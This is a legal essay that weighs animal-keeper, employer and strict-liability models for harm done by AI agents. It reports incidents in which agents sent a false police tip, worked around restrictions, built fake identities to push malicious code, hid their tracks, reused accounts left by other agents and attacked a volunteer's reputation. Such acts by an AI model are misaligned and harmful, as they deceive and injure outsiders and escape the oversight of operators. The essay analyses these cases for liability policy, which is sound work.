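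An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a fake murder tip, which went to spam and never reached the centre that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the department on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

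Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence". PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026) explains this as working around a restriction, instead of stopping, when a model cannot finish a task as given. The cases Anthropic described in detail arose in ordinary work such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms. The company thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but also that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

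The other incident was more serious. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by setting agents a hacking challenge on each. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

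In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

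To find out why this had happened, the institute put models into simulated copies of the original test, read their written reasoning and asked them what the test allowed (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated its targets as simulated people, on grounds that did not support that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

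### What counts as abnormal

Under section 23 of the Restatement, a keeper is strictly liable only for a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. All language models sometimes make things up. If the category is agents that run on language models, an agent that publishes a false statement has shown no abnormal tendency. Its operator would then not be strictly liable under section 23, even if they knew the agent would eventually publish something false. The breeding bull raises the same problem, because its danger is obvious but the rule treats it as ordinary.

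In the Philadelphia tip, for example, the model filled in a form with the sort of text that people put in such forms. The invented details were not unusual, and they mattered only because of who would receive them. Anthropic could have known everything about Haiku 4.5's tendency to invent details and still not have known of anything abnormal.

A claimant could describe the tendency more narrowly. Inventing a detail is common, but researching a named volunteer and publishing an attack on his character is not, and it was apparently unprecedented in February 2026. The narrower description makes it easier to show that the tendency is abnormal but harder to prove that the operator knew about it, because few agents will have done exactly that before. A broad description such as "persistence" has the opposite effect.

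The choice of category matters just as much. Any program that invents facts about people is abnormal compared with software in general, but almost none is abnormal compared with other agents running the same model. The Restatement's commentary allows that courts might one day consider bulls separately from cows. A court that took the same approach to agents could treat each model as its own category or compare it with rival models.

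The AISI test shows how that comparison might go. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. That is 21%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35 runs) and none for the other five models, which had 44 runs in total. On these numbers, Mythos 5 looks abnormal for an advanced model.

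But the numbers are small, and the comparison between models is rough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going outside the task, and some models may have had more of these runs than others. Similar behaviour was later found in other companies' models, which also helps a defendant argue that it is normal.

Another weakness of the American test is that it protects operators more as the problem spreads. Each published incident makes it easier to prove that operators know what agents are like, but harder to prove that the agent in question was unusual. Evidence about agents in general therefore does little to help a claimant under section 23, who needs evidence about a particular agent or at least a particular model.

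### Agents as wild animals

Section 22 of the Restatement, on wild animals, avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the individual animal or on what its keeper knew. But most agents do not fit its definition of a wild animal, which depends on domestication and the risk of personal injury. People use agents to manage calendars, shop and write code, so a court might well call them domestic, like the camel in *McQuaker*. An agent that only handles text and code is also unlikely to injure anybody. Even in the AISI test, with the filters off, 112 of the 122 runs involved no action against outsiders.

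There is still a case for treating all agents this way by statute. Nobody would have to argue about categories or find out what an operator had read, and operators would gain nothing by remaining ignorant. There is also a precedent, since German law already treats pets this way. The drawback is that the law would treat someone whose calendar assistant suddenly sends a false and damaging email the same as someone who had seen their agent do it a dozen times. That may be acceptable if insurance is cheap and serious harm is rare, but it abandons the distinction between operators who knew of a danger and those who didn't, which is what makes the keeper rule worth borrowing.

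A legislature could instead put only some agents in the wild category, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests. Of the paper's three examples, missing safeguards seem the most workable, because a court can check whether an operator switched them off. The AISI agents would have met this test. A category for open-source models without red-teaming is less satisfactory, because it would include many that people run at home for harmless purposes. "Known criminal features" would again require a court to decide what the operator knew. None of the three would clearly cover MJ Rathbun, whose personality file was mild and contained no tricks for defeating safety training.

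### How the English wording could reach ordinary agents

Section 2(2) of the Animals Act may cover behaviour that would count as normal under the American rule. After *Mirvahedy*, paragraph (b) covers a characteristic that is normal for a species but appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances, such as horses' tendency to bolt when terrified. On the evidence of both July incidents, agents similarly sometimes deceive people or get around restrictions when trying to finish a task.

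The claimant would need to identify the circumstances. If a language model is liable to make things up at any time, that tendency is like the horse's weight in *Clark v Bowlt*. It is normal and always present, so neither half of paragraph (b) applies. The claimant would do better to argue that agents tend to act against people who obstruct their goals, as a maintainer does by rejecting an agent's code.

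The AISI evidence for this argument is decent but incomplete. The institute thought that near-impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" solutions, and being given such a task looks like a particular circumstance. But in some runs the agents took unsanctioned action even though they had the information they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A defendant could argue that the behaviour is not a response to the difficulty of the task, since it also occurs when the task can be solved.

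Paragraph (a) also requires that the harm was either likely or, if it happened, likely to be severe. A rate of one run in five might be enough to show that harm was likely for Mythos 5 in a hacking test with its filters off. It is much less clear that anyone should have expected MJ Rathbun, whose task was to fix bugs, to attack a stranger. Likely severity would be easier to show, because an accusation against a named person can do severe damage even if agents rarely publish one. This assumes that the new statute would cover damage to reputation.

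If the claimant gets past these points, paragraph (c) is easy to prove against some defendants. An operator who knows how agents in general behave when something blocks them has the necessary knowledge, even if their own agent has never misbehaved. This follows from *Welsh v Stokes*, where it was enough to know that horses in general can rear. It would also repeat the oddity that Lord Scott complained of, because a software engineer who reads the research would be liable for an accident when a careless beginner would not.

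### Actual knowledge and reason to know

"Reason to know" satisfies the Restatement's test but not the English one. It is a technical term in American tort law, and the older Restatement (Second) of Torts defines it as having information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact. "Should know" applies when a reasonable person would have found the fact out in carrying out a duty to somebody else, so it may cover someone who has no information but ought to have looked. New York's courts use the phrase "should have known" for animals, though in practice they too look for signs that the owner had a chance to notice.

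Suppose a stranger emails an operator to complain that the operator's agent is posting lies about them. If the operator reads the email and checks the posts, the operator has actual knowledge. If the operator reads it but doesn't check the posts, the operator has reason to know. If the operator never reads it because the agent handles the inbox, the operator probably has neither, although a court could decide that the operator should have known.

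An agent may receive complaints about itself and reply to them, which no animal can do. The Animals Act treats a keeper as knowing what an employee in charge of the animal knew, but an agent is not a legal person and cannot be an employee. Under a strict test of actual knowledge, an operator would therefore benefit from having the agent answer complaints about itself. A statute could deal with this by treating any complaint sent to an agent's published address as received by its operator.

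The knowledge at issue here is of what an agent tends to do, whereas the "actual malice" test in defamation law concerns what the defendant knew about the truth of a particular statement.

### What could prove it

The operator's instructions are probably the best evidence, because the operator can hardly deny having read them. An instruction to find embarrassing facts about critics would come close to proving that the operator ordered the attack, which would make the keeper rule unnecessary. Vaguer combative wording, such as "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's file, proves only that the operator knew the agent would be stubborn. A claimant would still have to persuade the court that stubbornness and a personal attack belong to the same tendency.

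Prohibitions can also be evidence that whoever wrote them expected harm. Anthropic's list of things that Haiku 4.5 must never do shows that the company expected a model using random websites to do some damage without such rules, but it does not show that anyone had thought of false police tips. The AISI agents had no instruction to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access or approval). UK AISI explained that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, needed one. That was a fair excuse in July 2026, but it will be a poor one for anybody who has read the institute's report.

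For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a dog's earlier bite is an earlier complaint. The more closely the complaint matches the later harm, the better it shows that the operator knew of the danger. A complaint about a personal attack the agent published is good notice that it may publish another, but a maintainer's complaint about broken code is not. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had heard about the hostile reaction to it and replied that it should act more professionally. This is some evidence that the operator knew of the danger from then on, but only if the operator understood what people were reacting to.

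Logs are a harder case, because an agent can record everything it does without anyone reading the record. Mythos 5's unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on the 28th, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic took much longer to notice the police tip. In both cases the operator's systems contained the facts before any person knew them.

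It is uncertain whether an operator "has" information that sits unread on its computers. The argument that it does is strong for someone with a single agent, who might be able to read everything in an evening. It is weaker for a large company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for occasions when Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. No human could have read all of those. But a company that can search its transcripts by machine cannot easily argue that it had no way to find out what they contained. The New York court objected to rewarding owners who never look,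 and that objection is stronger against an operator whose agent records everything.

Unlike a dog owner, an operator can also question the agent. The answers are weak evidence of safety, even if the agent says it would never harass anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attacked in the same situations in which it had told them that an attack would harm real people.

Developers' warnings and test results are the most widely available evidence. Anthropic writes that earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, had described milder forms of the misconduct in those break-ins. On its help page for the browser agent Claude in Chrome, it warns that the product "still carries inherent risks" and that instructions hidden in a web page or email could trick it into unintended actions. When the extension appeared in August 2025, the company advised against letting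 it act without human intervention. By default, the agent asked before taking high-risk actions such as publishing (Willison, 2025).

A default like that helps a claimant because it identifies the dangerous act and the precaution. Someone who turned off the confirmation step and let the agent publish would find it hard to deny knowing that publication was risky. But a warning about one product is weaker evidence against someone running different software. MJ Rathbun's operator, who used OpenClaw with models from several companies, may never have seen the warning.

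The reason for the warning also matters. Willison reports that new protections cut the success rate of planted instructions in Anthropic's tests from 23.6% to 11.2%. An operator who knew this knew that roughly one such attack in nine still worked. That is quite specific notice that an agent may obey a malicious stranger, but not that it may harm somebody unprompted.

General warnings, by contrast, would make knowledge too easy to prove. If "AI can make mistakes" is enough, every operator knows, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Public databases raise the same difficulty. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems because of misconfigured tests. Even an operator who had read it would have learned about computer intrusions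 and nothing about false accusations. For the test to distinguish between operators, a court would have to require a warning about the particular kind of harm and evidence that it reached the defendant.

Defendants will also argue that a laboratory test is no guide to ordinary use. They can cite the institute, which stressed that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They reason that the model's justifications for believing this were often invalid, and so are a poor basis for assuming that it would behave better in the real world. This seems right on the question of notice, since an owner who saw a dog attack a realistic dummy would have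 reason to worry that it might attack a person.

### Copies, swapped models and edited instructions

A dog's bite is evidence mainly about that dog. A language model can run as millions of copies at once, all with the same underlying program, so in this respect an incident involving one copy is better evidence about the others than a bite is about other dogs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses how copying also makes it difficult to punish agents. Punishing a single copy achieves nothing if the user can open a new one, while punishing the whole model also affects copies that did nothing wrong.

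Identical copies can behave differently, however. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. A copy's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools, what it encounters during the task and chance. Someone who hears of one incident therefore learns more about how often copies misbehave than about a fixed character they all share.

A developer can know that its model has a rare dangerous tendency long before a typical operator sees any sign of it. Suppose a model attacks someone's reputation once in every 10,000 tasks. A person who gives it 20 tasks has about a 0.2% chance of seeing this happen, and could use it for years without any warning. A developer whose model performs a million tasks a day should expect about 100 attacks daily. If only misbehavior by an operator's own agent counted as notice, every copy would in effect get a free bite. But if the first attack anywhere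 counted as notice to everyone, people who had never heard of it would become liable. A reasonable compromise would be to treat an incident as notice to other operators of the same model once the developer has told them about it, at least if they use the agent for similar work.

Copies can also affect one another. One agent in the AISI test left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. When an operator stops an agent and starts a fresh one, the new agent may therefore continue what the old one began, even though the operator might suppose it has no history.

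Operators also swap models, as MJ Rathbun's did routinely. If an agent keeps its name, accounts and personality file but runs on a different model, it is not obvious whether it is still the same animal. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the hacking-test incident in October 2026. Both found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better but, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised more often that they were being tested. If training improved, an operator who upgrades after an incident has done something to remove the danger. But if the models recognised the tests, their good results are weak evidence of how the replacement will act outside one. An operator who has seen an attack should therefore have to give some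 reason for thinking that the old model caused it, since otherwise anyone could erase an agent's record by switching its model.

An agent that edits its own instructions may change without its operator noticing, just as a keeper may not notice that a placid puppy has become a bad-tempered dog. An agent's personality file is much easier to inspect than a dog's temper, since it is plain text and software can keep every earlier version with the date of each change. If MJ Rathbun wrote "Don't stand down" into its own file, which the operator's account leaves open, a version history could show when, but not that the operator had read the line. Under the English test, an operator who never opened the file would not know what it contained. Under the American test, knowing that the agent could rewrite its file is probably not enough either, because the ability to change is not itself a dangerous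 tendency. That ability does make the agent's earlier good behaviour a weaker excuse for not checking the file.

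## Who would be the keeper of an agent

A court has to decide who an agent's keeper is before it can ask what the keeper knew. A dog's keeper is usually obvious, because one household buys the dog, feeds it and holds the lead, but an agent's model, software, accounts and instructions may all come from different people.

### How the law defines a keeper

Under section 6 of the *Animals Act 1971*, anyone who owns or possesses an animal is its keeper. If a child under sixteen owns or possesses the animal, the head of the child's household is also a keeper. A person who gives up an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, so nobody can escape liability by turning an unwanted dog loose. Scotland has a separate statute, which deals expressly with abandoned and escaped animals in the section headed *Meaning of a keeper of an animal*.

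Some people who hold an animal are not its keepers. The English Act exempts anyone who takes an animal in only to prevent damage or to return it to its owner. The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, a licensing statute that defines a keeper by possession alone, also exempts vets and carriers.

The American Restatement likewise makes an owner or possessor liable. Many state statutes add the harbourer, someone who gives the animal a home. The Illinois statute defines an owner to include anyone who keeps or harbours an animal, has it in their care, or knowingly lets a dog stay on premises they occupy.

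Possessing an animal takes more than having it on one's land. *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024), by the defendants' law firm, DWF, describes a claim by a woman who kept two horses at the defendants' premises. One of them kicked her in the face as she opened a gate, and she blamed the defendants for startling it with a tractor. She argued that they were keepers because they had sometimes brought the horse in for her in bad weather. The court held that a possessor must have active control of the animal at the time of the accident, and rejected her claim under the Act. DWF suggests that a livery yard would also escape liability if a horse kicked a farrier who was holding it.

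### Ownership, control and benefit

Ownership is a poor guide to who keeps an agent. A dog breeder stops being the keeper after selling a puppy and handing it over, but a developer usually licenses its model rather than selling it. If owning the model were enough, the developer would be the keeper of every agent that used the model, including agents whose tasks the developer never saw. The operator may own only a personality file, some accounts and perhaps a computer.

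Possession is also hard to apply, because an agent's parts can be in several places. MJ Rathbun's software ran on its operator's virtual machine, but it used models from several providers and posted on GitHub. GitHub was rather like a landowner with someone else's horse in the field. Storing an agent's posts would not make a host its keeper, though the host may have other legal duties.

The *Bull* test of active control would cause more trouble, because people use agents precisely so that they do not have to control them from moment to moment. A dog's owner remains its keeper even while the owner is asleep, because ownership is enough. But if nobody clearly owns an agent, and possession requires active control, an agent that attacks someone while its user is asleep might have no keeper.

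A statute should therefore define the keeper by the power to control an agent, whether or not anyone was using that power at the time. The power to stop the agent is part of this, but would be too broad as the only test, because a developer can cut off an account, and a cloud company can shut down a rented server, without knowing what the agent is doing. A better definition would cover anyone who can both stop the agent and decide what it is for, by choosing its tasks, instructions or tools.

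When it is unclear who keeps an agent, it can help to ask who benefits from it. German courts consider who makes decisions about an animal and who pays for its upkeep in their own interest. On that approach, if an employee started an agent for work, the employer would be its keeper, not the employee. But benefit alone is weak evidence. MJ Rathbun's operator made no known profit from the agent, while the companies that supplied its models presumably earned fees.

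The rule that a keeper remains liable until someone else takes over transfers well to agents. An operator who loses interest in an agent but leaves it running on a rented server would still be its keeper. If a stranger hijacked the agent, the stranger would become a keeper, but the operator should remain one too, as the owner of a stolen dog does. The exemption for people who take in an animal to prevent damage is also worth copying. It would protect a security researcher who took over a runaway agent's server to shut it down.

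### A hobbyist, a company and a consumer

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish model providers from agent providers, who sell agents either as standalone services or as additions to existing software. A hobbyist can also assemble an agent at home, without an agent provider.

The hobbyist is the easiest of the three cases. Someone who runs free software on a home computer, writes the instructions and supplies the accounts is the agent's keeper. The writer of the free software is not a keeper, because they have no say in the agent's tasks and cannot stop it. The developer of the model would not normally be a keeper, although it might be liable for a defective product. If the hobbyist is fifteen, the English rule would make the head of the household a keeper as well.

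Suppose a shop uses a software vendor's agent to answer customers, and the agent starts sending abusive messages to someone who has complained. The shop wrote the instructions, connected the agent to its customer records and can switch it off. The vendor runs the agent on its own servers, chooses the model and can change the agent's behaviour overnight. Both the shop and the vendor have enough control to be keepers.

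The Animals Act allows for several keepers, since it makes "any person who is a keeper" liable. For an ordinary animal, each keeper's liability depends partly on what that keeper knew. If the same rule applied to agents, a vendor that had seen the same abuse at twenty other shops could be liable even if this shop, which had no warning, was not. If both were liable, the customer could recover the full loss from either, and the shop and the vendor could then dispute how to divide it. Their contract could settle who finally paid, but it could not take away the customer's claim.

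A consumer with a subscription assistant has less control. Suppose the consumer asks the assistant to recover a deposit from a landlord, and it sends threats. The consumer chose the task and could have cancelled it, but the provider chose the model, tools and safeguards, and can withdraw the assistant from everyone at once. The consumer resembles someone who hires a horse for the afternoon. The stable still owns the horse, but the rider possesses it, so both may be keepers.

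In practice, the provider would usually have to pay, because it is much more likely to know about the dangerous tendency. The consumer could have to pay if they had ignored an earlier complaint or turned off a confirmation step. The Ninth Circuit looked to the user in the case of Perplexity's shopping assistant, but a statute on compensation need not do the same.

### The employer analogy

The main alternative to treating an agent as an animal is to treat it as an employee. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of the job. The employer must pay even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully and had no warning of trouble.

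*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) argues that the law of principal and agent suits AI better than the law of products or animals. An AI system is "judgment-proof", meaning that a claimant who won against it would have nothing to collect, so liability can only influence the principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts. The principal is also best placed to take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, whereas the victim can do little to avoid the harm. Lior concludes that the principal should be strictly liable.

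Lior thinks the other analogies reduce to that of principal and agent. An animal, like an AI agent, cannot pay damages, so the law makes its keeper pay, and the keeper is in effect a principal. This is a fair account of why a human has to pay, but the two rules impose liability in different circumstances. An employer can be liable for an employee's first wrong, however surprising, while the keeper of a domestic animal is usually strictly liable only if they knew it had a dangerous tendency.

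That difference could decide a claim against MJ Rathbun's operator. A human employee with the same job who attacked Shambaugh on the project blog would probably have been acting within the scope of that job, if only because the attack was meant to get the code accepted. The operator would be liable for any tort in the first post under the employer model, but could argue under the animal model that they had no reason to expect the attack.

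The employer analogy also handles harmful speech better than the animal analogy. Employers are already liable for lies that employees tell in the course of their work, while the animal rules were written for bites and broken fences. The employer analogy also has intuitive appeal for businesses. The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that a company should stand by its agents' statements, "whether human or AI".

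An employer is normally liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and software cannot commit one. A court that treated an agent like an employee would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. That question is manageable for a threatening email, but harder when an agent sends a stranger ten thousand polite messages in an hour, which no human could do. The animal rule avoids this comparison because the court does not have to decide whether the animal was careless.

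The animal rule also describes the keeper's own part more accurately. It makes people pay for the risk of keeping a dangerous animal, without treating the animal's acts as their own. In a forum exchange titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant objected to a proposal to treat an AI's acts as its user's own, and thought it "deranged" for the law to treat an animal's bite as if "I myself had intentionally bitten the victim". The animal rule also developed partly for private households, so it fits a hobbyist more naturally than a rule about employers does.

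Neither analogy makes it much easier to identify the defendant. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* asks whether an AI acts for its user, the company that made it, itself or nobody. Lior accepts that the exact definition of a principal may vary, as long as those in control are liable. For the shop and its vendor, Lior's approach leads to the same two defendants as the keeper rule.

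*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law mainly to explain what can go wrong when people delegate work to software. Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are allowed, when the agent should ask for consent and whether it may pass work to other agents. The user also knows less than the agent does about the agent's actions. Principals have the same problems with human agents, and agency law addresses them with rules about authority, loyalty and disclosure.

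Animal law has little to offer on such questions, because people do not give animals business instructions to interpret. Yet Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual remedies for human agents, will work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions that are impossible to interpret. In this respect a software agent is closer to an animal, because the law has to act on its keeper. Agency law also normally requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and it is not clear what it would mean for software to agree.

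The employer analogy therefore better explains liability for ordinary delegated work and for harm done by words, while the animal analogy better explains liability for behaviour that nobody wanted and that has no close human equivalent. For a company that uses agents to deal with the public, the employer analogy seems stronger.

### Porcaro's proposal for joint liability

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would avoid choosing between the user and the company behind the model. American law imposes strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro suggests that advanced AI should count as one, because developers cannot fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure.

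Under this proposal, the hosting provider and the user of a model might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it, so the victim could collect the whole sum from either. Porcaro seems to use "hosting provider" to mean a company whose servers run the model, not a site like GitHub where an agent's words merely appear, since one of the essay's examples is a scam that relies on a model in the cloud.

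Porcaro wrote in July 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. In Porcaro's view, strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research, and would give companies a financial reason to improve their safeguards. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are pushing to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

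The proposal would help a victim whose attacker is anonymous or poor, because the hosting provider would usually be easy to find and able to pay. But Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, so courts would have to stretch it to cover stolen data. They would have to stretch it at least as far to cover a ruined reputation. The Restatement also excludes activities in common use, which is a serious obstacle now that so many people use AI. And if a hobbyist runs a freely downloadable model at home, there is no hosting provider to sue.

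The proposal works best for powerful models that companies test with few safeguards, as in the Hugging Face case. If it applied to every model, it would treat the provider of a calendar assistant like someone who uses dynamite, even if nobody had seen the assistant do harm.

### California's AB 316

Whichever analogy a court adopts, a defendant may argue that the agent acted on its own. California no longer accepts this defence under AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

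The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, said in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that it would ensure accountability, and mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

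AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable or specify who an agent's keeper is. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. If MJ Rathbun's operator were sued under Californian law, they could not rely solely on the fact that the agent wrote the post by itself. They could still argue that nobody would have expected a bug-fixing agent to attack a volunteer, which for many operators is the better argument.

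Courts elsewhere may reach a similar result without a statute. Jones Walker, another law firm, cites Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the airline argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer because the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for itself. A Canadian tribunal disagreed. Cases are harder when the operator, unlike the airline, is not easy to identify.

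### Finding an anonymous operator

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward but never gave a name. In the United States, a victim can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to hand over records that might identify the defendant. In England, the victim can seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 case, to get identifying information from a third party that was mixed up in the wrongdoing, even innocently.

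The Constitution protects anonymous speech, so American courts do not identify anonymous speakers merely because somebody has sued them. In Doe v Cahill (2005), a town councillor in Delaware wanted to identify someone who had criticised him online. The state's supreme court required him to try to notify the critic and to produce evidence for the parts of his claim that he could prove without knowing the critic's identity. He did not have to prove the critic's state of mind at that stage. He still lost, because the court thought that readers would take the comments as opinion.

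Courts should treat a claim under a keeper rule similarly. The victim can show what the agent did and what harm followed, but can hardly prove what an unknown operator knew about it. If courts required that proof first, operators would be better protected from liability if they hid their identity.

Even if the operator of MJ Rathbun was careful, each company that supplied the agent's models may have held the operator's billing details or network address. A developer can therefore help a victim identify the operator even if the developer is not a keeper. An operator who runs a downloaded model at home and hides their network address is much harder to trace, and a court order may achieve little if the operator lives abroad.

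Dog law includes measures to identify a dog's keeper before anyone gets hurt. In England, keepers must have their dogs microchipped by the age of eight weeks and register their contact details on a database. Many American cities and counties require a licence and a numbered tag. Alan Chan and other researchers have proposed identifiers that could link an AI agent's actions to information about the agent and the people behind it.

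An identifier for an agent would have to travel with its messages, because a victim cannot catch the agent and scan it. A registry could keep the operator's name private and release it under a court order, much as a pet's microchip shows a stranger only a number. The main weakness is that people who want to use agents for harassment will not register them, so registration would do more to identify careless operators than malicious ones. Hosts could refuse to let unregistered agents post, but they would first have to detect them, and an agent can pose as a human.

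### Operators who cannot pay

Finding the operator is of little use to a victim if the operator has no money. Some animal laws address this by requiring keepers to have liability insurance. Britain requires it for a licence to keep a dangerous wild animal, and the German state of Lower Saxony requires it for every dog older than six months.

A similar rule for agents would be easiest to enforce through the companies that sell them, which could include insurance in the subscription. Enforcing it against hobbyists would be as difficult as making them register. Insurers would also have little experience to base premiums on, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas dog bites happen separately.

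Insurance also fails when nobody can identify the operator. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a third approach to harm by agents, alongside liability and immunity, in which a no-fault scheme compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Britain has a similar scheme for road accidents, in which insurers jointly fund compensation for people injured by untraced drivers. A fund for victims of agents would need a clear definition of the harm it covered, because a damaged reputation is harder to verify than a broken leg. It would also do little to make operators careful unless it could recover the money from them later.

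### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Delaware is considering a different approach, in which a company run by an agent would have its own money and be liable in its own name. A resolution signed in July 2025 directed the state's AI commission to design a test programme, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, and a single member, either a person or a business, would own it.

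Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies was still a draft bill on 19 November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that legislators were likely to introduce it in 2027. On 26 October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee wrote to the governor asking for documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

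Under the draft, the company is responsible for its own debts. The member is generally not liable for what the agent does if the company was "adequately capitalized" at the time. The member loses this protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by allowing it to do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. The bill's main drafter compared the arrangement to an ordinary limited liability company.

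Such a company would be much easier to sue than MJ Rathbun's operator. Its founding document would name the member, and it would need an office in Delaware where a claimant could deliver legal papers. The agent would have to record all its actions. The draft also presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent possesses or could work out from its training, so the company could not claim ignorance of something in the logs because no human had read them. It further presumes that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. These presumptions would supply the state of mind that is missing when an agent is treated as an employee.

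In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that the plan would create "a defined target" for damages, and that these businesses would move offshore without a legal home. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits companies to the programme. Nay founded Norm Ai, the firm leading the project. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls this overlap "the catch".

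How much a victim can recover depends on how much money the company has. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum funding and makes insurance optional. In this respect the plan is close to the Roman rule that let an owner surrender the animal and pay no more. But the plan may protect owners less than it appears to, because the member must keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities, and the company's creditors can enforce that duty. A victim who won a large judgment might use this duty to reach the member's own money, even though another section exempts the member from liability for the company's debts. The drafters should resolve this conflict before anyone relies on the exemption.

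The safeguards also mainly protect people who do business with the company. The agent must tell them the member's name, a registration number and how to complain, but it need not tell a stranger it writes about. Quinn notes that many of the records given to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a victim might learn of earlier complaints only through a lawsuit.

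The plan would also not reach the operators who are hardest to sue. Only businesses organised in Delaware could apply, and they would need capital, a fee and the committee's approval. Someone anonymously running an experimental agent from home would have no reason to join.

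## Defamation: what must be proved when an agent wrote the words

A court could decide that MJ Rathbun's operator was its keeper and still award Shambaugh nothing under the animal rules, because those rules cover injured people and damaged property. Damage to a reputation falls under defamation law. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion on false statements by Google's AI tools, lists five elements of defamation. The statement must be defamatory, which roughly means that it would make other people think less of the claimant. The defendant must have published it to a third party. The statement must also refer to the claimant, the third party must be able to understand its defamatory meaning, and it must cause injury.

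The statement must also be false, and on public matters the claimant generally has to prove that it is false. The US Constitution also requires fault, which is the main difficulty for a keeper rule.

### Publishing words that nobody read

Publication in defamation law means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. If an agent sends an accusation only to its subject, nobody has published it. MJ Rathbun's attack was on a public blog and named Shambaugh in the title, so the dispute would be over who published it.

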